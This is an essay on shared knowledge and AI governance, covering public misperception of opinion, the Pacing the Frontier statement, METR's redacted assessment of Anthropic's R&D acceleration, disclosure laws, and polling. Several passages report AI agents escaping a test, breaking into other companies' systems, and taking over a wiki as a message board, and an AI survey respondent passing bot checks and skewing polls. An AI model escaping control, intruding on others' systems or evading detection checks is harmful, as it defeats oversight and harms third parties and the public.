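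People can also keep up a custom because they don't realise how many others dislike it. Psychologists call a group's shared mistake about what its own members think "pluralistic ignorance". *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) models how this happens. In the model, a person can publicly back a new norm, back the old one, or say nothing. The choice depends on the direct benefit of the new norm, the downside of speaking, the person's own attitude, and the attitude they think others have. Both attitudes range from −1 (for the old norm) to 1 (for the new one).

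Suppose someone's own attitude stays at 0.5, speaking up carries a penalty of 0.3, the new norm brings no direct benefit, and her attitude and the average attitude of others carry equal weight. If she thinks that average is −0.4, backing the new norm is worth 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.2, so she keeps quiet. If she thinks it is −0.9, her best choice is to speak up for the old norm, which she privately opposes. If she learns that it is actually 0.5, she speaks up for the new norm.

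Gavrilets and colleagues also find that the mistake can arise even when nobody hides anything, because attitudes can change faster than people's beliefs about each other's attitudes. In societies with flexible norms, the gap is large but closes quickly, while in strict ones it builds up more slowly and lasts longer. They conclude that strict societies need to make speaking less risky, for instance through anonymity or legal protection.

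### How far people misjudge each other

The best measurements of how well people know what others think come from climate policy. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) compares 6,119 American adults' estimates of national support for four policies with polls that Yale researchers ran the same year, using the same policy descriptions and survey company. Support ranged from 66% to 80%, but the average estimates ranged from 37% to 43%. For example, 67% supported a carbon tax, but the average estimate was 37%. Democrats and Republicans both underestimated support, as did people in every state.

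The pattern is not limited to the United States. Andre and colleagues (2024) analysed a survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) reports that 69% of respondents were willing to give 1% of their income to help address climate change, but respondents thought only 43% of others were.

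However, the size of the gap depends heavily on the question. In the same global data, Germans underestimated each other by 28 points. But in *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues report asking Germans about five climate statements in September 2021. The typical respondent was close to the truth and slightly overestimated agreement on four of them. Measured support can also vary with the wording. In one German poll, 73% called taxing aviation fuel a good idea, while in Barnfield and colleagues' survey only 60% agreed that the government should impose such a tax. Sparkman and colleagues guarded against this by matching the wording, but some of their respondents may still have been guessing how many people would support a policy once they had to pay for it.

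Part of the gap may come from how people estimate percentages in general. *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* reports five experiments with 5,081 people, in which participants overestimated how many others donate money or engage politically for the climate but underestimated broad support. People who are unsure tend to avoid extreme guesses, so they guess too low for common things and too high for rare ones. This tendency would pull guesses about a true figure of 67% down towards 50%, but Sparkman and colleagues' respondents guessed well below 50%.

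Nobody seems to have measured the same gap for AI policy by asking people both what they want and what they think others want. The closest study, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), surveyed 327 specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with language. On average, they predicted that 47% of their colleagues would agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They predicted quite accurately, however, how evenly the field was split over whether artificial general intelligence should be an important concern. Michael and colleagues wrote that, thanks to the survey, "we can know that we know that it's controversial", which is close to Lewis's definition of common knowledge.

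Only about 5% of eligible researchers responded, and most of them used Twitter, where the loudest views may not be typical. Even so, the survey shows that experts can badly misjudge opinion in their own field on some questions while judging it well on others. It is therefore unsafe to assume that the public underestimates support for AI regulation just because Americans underestimate support for a carbon tax.

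### Whether correcting the mistake changes anything

Barnfield and colleagues also ran an experiment around the German election of 2021. They showed half of 2,801 people a summary of polls that found high support for climate action, and two weeks later they questioned the 2,019 who came back. The summary raised estimates of public support for most of the measures by two or three points, and for a carbon tax by about eight points among those who had started with the lowest estimates. But people's own opinions and their plans to fly less or change energy supplier hardly changed. They became slightly more likely to expect parliament to pass some climate laws, but this effect had disappeared two weeks later.

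The experiment is a weak test of what happens when people discover a hidden majority, because Germans had not underestimated each other much. *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support* (Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger error. Americans underestimated support for 20 policies to protect future generations, none of them about AI, by between 28 and 46 points. In a further study of 796 people, those who saw the true figures for ten such policies became more supportive themselves. However, they answered immediately afterwards and did not have to act on their support. In *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, corrections had some effect on people's stated willingness to donate, but none on what they actually gave.

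Correcting people's beliefs about what others think has changed behaviour elsewhere. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) found that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Learning how many did raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service from 23% to 32%. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) cites this as evidence that misperception, rather than real agreement, had sustained the norm.

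The two-developer example suggests why the results differ. News about other people should matter most to someone whose choice depends on how others will react, such as a Saudi husband who fears his neighbours' disapproval. A German deciding whether she believes in a carbon tax mostly doesn't have to consider how others will react, so such news gives her little reason to change her opinion.

All these experiments also have a gap, because each participant saw the figures alone and had no reason to think that the rest of the country had seen them too. The pollster who visits members of parliament one by one creates the same situation. The experiments show what happens when people individually learn what others think, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a whole society learns it together.

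### July 2026

Two events in the summer of 2026 came closer to that. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Hugging Face had noticed and stopped the intrusion by itself and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Each company had known only part of what happened. After the disclosure, everyone in the industry knew about it, and knew that rivals, officials and journalists knew too. People worried about AI agents escaping control no longer had to persuade others that it could happen.

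Others soon used the incident as common ground. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said in a podcast that it might be necessary to pace AI development. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) cited reports of AI agents hacking companies as a "warning shot to us all". The consultancy Engagious tested messages about AI risk on conservative and liberal focus groups. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends an argument for safety rules that mentions the break-in, because that argument worked with both groups. Focus groups can show that a message appeals to people, but not that it will change how they vote.

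The break-in also taught people something new about what AI agents would do, so it is impossible to say how much of the reaction came from the new fact and how much from everyone learning it together. The mood also changed gradually. Axios notes that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had already called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development.

The second event is a purer example. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement published on 28 July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow the automation of AI research. An early count on its website gives 1,171 signatures from employees of leading AI companies. Nolan reported more than 1,200 the day after it appeared, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 by early August. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists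 of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The statement's claims about the technology were already familiar, but it added names that all the other signers could see.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He added that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

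But *Pacing the Frontier* created less common knowledge than the number of signatures suggests. A petition shows that certain people hold a view, but not how many of their colleagues share it. According to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, 533 of the 1,134 signers worked at Anthropic and only 191 at Google, which has well over 100,000 employees. Of all the signers, 267 were anonymous. Gavrilets and colleagues recommend making it safer to speak where dissent is risky, and anonymity does that, but a colleague who sees "Anonymous, OpenAI" doesn't know whom to approach.

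The signers also didn't promise anything. They signed as individuals and asked for the option to slow down later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they "don't want a pause". In the two-developer example, each chief executive said they would slow down if the other did. Here, employees have said they want somebody to build the tools that would make such an offer credible. That could raise each company's confidence in the others, but probably not to 60%. And about 98% of the first day's signers worked for four American companies, so an American developer who worries mainly about Chinese competitors learned very little about what those competitors would do.

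The statement also says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Readers therefore learned together that many insiders want a way to slow down and that none of them expects anyone to go first. This is useful for companies in a prisoner's dilemma, because it explains why they need outside enforcement, but it could strengthen the expectation that keeps companies like the two in the table racing.

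Altman said that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, apparently without waiting for anyone else, which is a small sign that the pressure isn't absolute. A company that has just lost control of its own agents may find it risky to carry on. A better test of what the signatures achieved would be a company taking a step that makes sense only if its rivals follow, such as opening its training runs to inspectors on condition that the others do the same.

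## Knowledge of the stakes: what AI developers know and the public does not

Two weeks after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Anthropic opened its records to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic asked nothing of its rivals in return. METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of AI. If each model helps to build the next one sooner, dangerous abilities could arrive suddenly, and a country considering a slowdown would have less time than its legislators assume.

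Nobody outside Anthropic could have found this out alone. Anyone can test the models Anthropic sells, but its strongest models were not on sale, and its records of how staff build them are private. Reliable knowledge of the stakes can be limited to a few people, as oil companies' knowledge of climate change once was.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the results of work by four METR researchers from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the list of what they saw. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The list included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, headcounts, code output, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and documents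 about research that AI had done by itself. The team also held about 15 interviews, which left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

The main published figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on everything they had seen, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

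That is a wide range for a legislature. If its members worry about an ability that would have been three years away at the old pace, they have about two years and four months at 1.3 times that pace and one year at three times.

METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, progress without that help would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. The timing also fits METR's explanation, since Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the speed-up seems to begin around October 2025, when Anthropic's model Claude became good enough to write code alone for hours.

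Anthropic's own staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying that the newest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so METR may have overestimated the speed-up for messier work. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. On the other hand, the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR found no shortage of data, computing power or ideas that seemed likely to stop progress within a year. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information,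 and it said it was not confident.

### What readers could not check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, though it could not describe some items clearly without revealing them.

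The public therefore had access to METR's conclusions but only part of its evidence. Readers could learn that METR believes the figure is about two, but they could not fully assess whether the evidence supports that belief.

The philosopher Toby Ord examined the published test scores and pointed out that one model, Mythos, came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and that bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. A line drawn through all the scores treats that jump as a lasting increase in speed. Allowing for it, Ord put the speed-up at about 1.4. According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thought this mattered little for METR's verdict, because the scores were not METR's main reason for reaching it, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic had not redacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the higher figure more seriously,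 but outsiders cannot work out how far that evidence should move them from 1.4 towards 2.

METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Its team disagreed about the evidence, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Readers of the public version know that the team disagreed, but not who had the better arguments.

They did have some independent evidence. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on the result using public data, but ended up convinced by it. Later in November, OpenAI published richer data about its own work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure. Perhaps the two companies really differ. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*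 uses data on real work at OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is improving much more slowly than popular forecasts assume. It also says that Anthropic has not released data of the same quality.

Many forecasters nevertheless changed their estimates after METR published its report. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a much smaller speed-up in 2026, called the report a big update towards superintelligence within one or two years. If METR misread the hidden evidence, all the forecasters who relied on its report share the same error, and correlated errors of this kind weaken Condorcet's theorem.

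thezvi found it odd that anyone was surprised, since the companies had been saying much the same thing for months. Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. This counts against the idea that Anthropic had kept the public in the dark about the speed-up. What people had lacked was partly a reason to believe it. A company preparing to sell shares may want to look fast to investors and safe to regulators, so an outsider's figure carries weight even when it is close to the company's own.

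That weight depends on METR's independence. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access and free use of their models. Mother Jones reports that one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR's updated policy would require someone in that situation to step aside. Critics also worry that METR needs the company's goodwill to get access at all. These ties would matter less if readers could see the evidence, because they could then judge the argument without having to judge METR.

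### Just under two

METR's second task was to review what Anthropic had told the public in August. Anthropic wrote in its risk report that month that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

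The indicator's value of 1.97 was consistent with the public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2." But a reader could reasonably have imagined 1.3, and had no way of knowing that the company itself was unsure whether the factor was above or below 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

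The line matters because Anthropic had tied precautions to it. The company plans to make its models much harder to steal, and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development, by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

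The third premise of the argument about shared knowledge depends on missing facts that could have changed a decision, and this is one of them. If readers had known in August how close the estimate was to two, they could have asked whether the precautions were ready. There is no evidence of how Anthropic or any government would have responded.

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report, including METR's own tests of the model. It did not accept Anthropic's argument, because the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed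 up research before it could do all of it. Readers who saw only Anthropic's summary of the survey could not have discovered the miscounted answer.

Even METR's published criticism depends on what companies allow. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic allowed its publication and redacted nothing. But when a company does veto a review, the public may never learn that the review existed, so the reviews published under such terms could be more favorable than reviews overall. The terms of the November assessment were better in this respect, because METR could at least tell readers that evidence was missing.

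### The case for redaction

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, answered the criticism on the day METR reported. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints the statement in full. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially. More importantly, McCandlish said, it could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was investigating. McCandlish called this a trade-off that the company was still weighing, but thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

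Companies have a strong argument for keeping training methods secret. Once a company publishes a method, it cannot make it secret again. Competitors can read anything published for citizens, and they could start using the method the same week, while a legislature might take a year to hold a hearing. Anthropic also gave METR access without any law requiring it to, and METR was free to reach its own conclusions. If inviting evaluators meant losing trade secrets, fewer companies would invite them.

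But the argument protects some facts much better than others. The table sorts them by who could use them.

| Fact about a developer | Use to a legislature | Use to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| How fast its best models are improving, including unreleased ones | High, because it shows how much time is left to act | Low, because it shows that the speed is possible but not how to reach it |
| How much of the speed-up comes from AI | High, because it bears on whether the speed-up will feed on itself | Fairly low, though it hints at where to invest |
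| Whether data, computing power or ideas are running short | High, because it bears on whether the speed-up will last | Moderate, because it reveals plans and weak points |
| Which training methods produced the gains | Low | High |

Anthropic is justified in withholding the information in the last row, because a legislator deciding whether to limit computing power doesn't need the recipe for a training run. To its credit, the company let METR publish estimates for the first two rows. Withholding the third is harder to justify. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, though this may be what a legislature most needs to judge whether it has one year or three to act.

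The job is also harder than the table suggests, because the evidence for one row may be in another. A company can usually publish a conclusion without giving away a secret, but publishing the evidence for it may reveal one. For example, to show that AI caused most of the speed-up, METR might have to describe particular discoveries that AI made, and those could be the methods that rivals want.

One solution is to show the evidence to legislators but not to the public. thezvi, taking up a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena the full report. A committee could then question METR and Anthropic behind closed doors. Legislators voting on a slowdown would be better informed, and citizens could compare the judgement of two bodies instead of relying on one. Citizens still couldn't check the evidence themselves, so the legislature would have reliable knowledge that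 the rest of the country didn't share.

What competitors choose to publish is another test of the secrecy argument. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI released figures in late November on how its models' perplexity had improved over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI asked other companies to publish the same figures and proposed using them to pace development. So at least one company thinks it can safely reveal a trend without revealing the methods behind it. This doesn't show that Anthropic could have published everything it removed, because much of that was other kinds of evidence.

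### What METR wants the public to know

Before it went to Anthropic, METR had recommended in March 2025 that the US government measure how far leading AI developers had automated their research. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises METR's proposal from a few months later: developers should share more about how they train models and what their internal models can do, even if they never release them. The most sensitive information could go only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR acknowledged that a duty to report risks might discourage companies from looking for them.

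In October 2026 METR published a further proposal, on how to keep the public better informed. It listed broad questions about AI-accelerated research that METR thinks people need answered to judge the risk of losing control of AI. In November METR organised its conclusions about Anthropic around these questions. This approach starts from what the public needs to know. If companies choose the questions, they can publish hundreds of accurate pages without mentioning how fast their unreleased models are improving.

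Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is little point in sending auditors to verify companies' safety claims while those claims are too vague to be true or false. Cotra thinks investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Companies could then copy each other's safety practices in enough detail to find out whether they work. Scientists who gain nothing from faster AI could join the discussion, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies.

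The first benefit depends on competitors learning from the evidence, which conflicts with McCandlish's argument. It is worth telling a rival about a better way to catch a misbehaving AI agent, but perhaps not about a faster way to train one. Cotra accepts that evaluators will always have to leave something out. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it described its methods but did not publish the instructions it had given its own AI tools.

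### Laws, auditors and investors

Laws can require disclosures that companies would rather not make. California's SB 53, the oldest of the American state laws on frontier developers, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risks they have identified from using their models internally, which is where the speed-up at Anthropic took place. But California's public records law doesn't cover those summaries, and developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions, so officials learn more than the public does. A doubling in the pace of research also doesn't count as a critical safety incident under the law, which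 reserves that category for events such as a loss of control that injures someone.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to publish frameworks, and shortens the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 72 hours. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so damage to its reputation may be the bigger deterrent.

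Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest in checking developers' claims. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Auditors can examine the evidence behind a company's summary, which ordinary readers can't do. But if Cotra is right that safety claims are vague, a company could pass an audit by keeping promises that require little of it.

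The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The fullest information goes to officials, who must keep trade secrets confidential. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

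The American federal government relies on voluntary agreements. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) describes how AI companies let intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release. A check just before release can miss a model that a company is already using to build its successor. The companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should measure. The auditors will also have a reason to please the companies that hire them, unlike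 METR, which takes no fees.

Some state regulation of AI may not last. Trump has signed executive orders to limit it, and a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin attacked the company for the draft and for a "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on the internal use of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by listing decisions the company had made for safety to its own disadvantage, including its position on SB 53.

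The plainest statement about Anthropic's threshold appeared in its share prospectus, which was subject to a disclosure law written for investors. A company that sells shares to the public, unlike a developer that stays private, has to disclose serious risks to its business, and investors can sue if it leaves them out. In one version of the prospectus, Anthropic said it might soon reach its threshold for sharply accelerated progress. In an amended version on 10 November, five days after METR reported, Anthropic said it had reached the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Investors and the public learned this on the same day, but the filing didn't include the evidence that METR had been unable to publish.

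### Staff who speak out

Employees can sometimes tell outsiders what no law requires a company to publish. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

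The two accounts are partly compatible. A company that gives evaluators access needs rules about what staff may tell them, and a researcher could break such a rule while trying to give an evaluator an honest picture. An outsider would need to read the messages, which are confidential, to judge whether the rule was reasonable and the punishment fair.

Whichever account is right, the dismissals can affect what evaluators learn. METR's work at Anthropic relied on about 15 interviews and on two staff members who met the team frequently. Such staff will be more guarded if they can't tell which remark might get them fired. California's whistleblower rules offer limited help because they protect staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but not those who report it to METR.

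### When the information is already old

Anthropic's August report described the company as it stood on 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi remarks that a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier. METR's correction came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date the report described. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about seven months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic therefore already had stronger models when the public learned that the July models might have crossed the warning threshold.

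Yearly reports fall even further behind. In October 2025 Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were updating the International AI Safety Report between editions. Since the start of that year, leading models had gone from correctly answering about 5% of the questions in one very hard exam to about 25%. If Anthropic keeps up its recent pace, an Illinois auditor visiting once a year will find two years' worth of change at each visit.

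Strict reporting deadlines help with events. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and that OpenAI seems to have known for months before the incident became public. A 72-hour rule could shorten such a delay if the incident were serious enough for the law to cover it. But a speed-up has no obvious date from which to count 72 hours, so for trends a legislature would do better with a few figures that every developer publishes each month, such as the perplexity data that OpenAI has proposed.

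Even then, the public would learn only what the companies had noticed. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic also warned its investors that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration straight away and might fail to do so again.

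## Knowledge of interests: finding out what people want

A legislature that knew exactly how fast AI was improving would still need to know who would gain from slowing it down, who would lose, and what each group would accept. Suppose a limit on computing power would protect illustrators' commissions but delay a drug for 10,000 patients. If the legislature knows only that most voters favour the limit, it will pass the limit and delay the drug. If it also knows that the patients would accept a limit that exempted medical research, and that the illustrators don't care about the exemption, it can pass a law that neither group opposes.

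People often reveal what they would accept only when a question includes a price. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% of people supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12% at $50. A company that knew how far support fell might offer to cover the increase instead of assuming from the first figure that residents would welcome the centre.

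Every way of finding out what people want misses something. Polls reach people who would never write to a minister, but they give a passing thought the same weight as a lifelong conviction. Consultations, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and invites comments, gather strong feelings and technical detail, but only from people who choose to reply. Lobby groups know their members' business thoroughly but represent only those members. Citizens' assemblies give a few dozen people time to learn about a question but leave everyone else out. Elections give politicians a reason to listen, but each voter has to express a view on every issue with one choice. A vote may show almost nothing about what people want on AI, because few Americans think either major party would handle it better, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

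### What Americans tell pollsters

The same article reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast".

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar question, asked in February, that included "not sure" as an answer. In that survey, 63% said "too quickly", almost the same as in October, and 16% weren't sure. The other two views together had only 21%, compared with 35% in October. The surveys were months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people without a settled view tend to choose "about right" when they have to pick a view.

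Wording matters more when pollsters ask whether AI is good or bad. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that chose their participants at random, and pessimists outnumber optimists in all five. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* covers one of these surveys and also reports that 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. The table gives results from four of the five surveys.

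| Survey in 2026 | What it asked about | Positive | Negative | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Annenberg, June–July | Effect on the country over ten years | 17% | 42% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, March | More good or more harm | 34% | 55% | 11% |
| Ipsos, October | Good or bad for society | 42% | 57% | 1% |

The pessimists' lead ranges from 15 to 43 points, largely because some surveys make it much easier than others to avoid taking sides. A campaigner could truthfully say that either 9% or 42% of Americans feel positive about AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, however, describes a poll of voters in which slightly more people expected AI to be helpful (42%) than harmful (39%).

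The figures on extinction are even more sensitive to wording. When Quinnipiac asked in September how concerned people were that AI "could potentially threaten human survival", 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned. A month later, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% told Ipsos there was a high risk of human extinction due to AI. Both figures can be right, since a person may be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely. Legislators can't learn from either figure how much people would give up to reduce the risk.

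The Ipsos survey also found that 50% of Americans think AI is good for them personally, while 42% think it is good for society. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) found a similar gap: 40% expect a negative effect on society over 20 years, and 31% expect one on themselves. A legislature that relies on the answers about society is partly counting people's guesses about other people's interests. The climate surveys showed that people can be bad at judging what others think.

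Many respondents also know little about the subject. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 34% of adults felt they knew "just some" about AI and 19% "hardly anything". Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that Pew avoids technical terms such as "algorithmic bias" in its questions, and that about a fifth of people say they are not sure when asked some of these questions.

Unfamiliarity may help to explain why opinion has changed so much less than the technology. In 2023, Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a poll in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The October 2026 result is similar, despite three years of rapid progress. People may have a firm view that new facts don't change, or they may be expressing a general feeling about technology and the companies behind it, which might change if they learned more.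 Young adults are an exception. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern among older Americans rose mainly between 2021 and 2023, but has kept rising among those under 30, 55% of whom are now more concerned than excited.

### Opinion in other countries

An American majority can't speak for everyone American AI companies affect. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries and finds more excitement in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America. According to *Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026), 64% of people in the Asia-Pacific countries are excited and 39% are nervous (some are both). In Europe, 39% are excited and 56% are nervous, and in North America, 47% are excited and 50% are nervous. But excitement about AI products doesn't imply support for building more powerful models as fast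 as possible. An Indonesian who loves a translation app, for example, may still want a limit on training runs.

Gallup found a similar divide in 37 countries, and *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more fearful. Yet the Foundation for American Innovation found that the Americans who use AI most are more optimistic. These findings could both be true if heavy users are more optimistic in every country, but something else about rich countries, such as having more well-paid office jobs to lose, makes everyone there more worried. A government therefore shouldn't assume that opposition will fade as more of its citizens use AI.

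### Survey respondents who don't exist

AI can now answer pollsters' questions. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that took on an invented person's age, income and education and answered consistently with them. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the checks that survey companies use to catch bots and careless people. When a question asked humans to type one number and AI models another, it always typed the number meant for humans. Westwood also showed that someone could instruct it to push a poll's results in a chosen direction.

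The experiment shows that an AI agent can complete a survey undetected once somebody gives it the link. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this is much easier than joining a survey company's panel, building a believable history there and taking part repeatedly without leaving suspicious patterns. They add that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can reproduce the result. One of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in reassuring customers.

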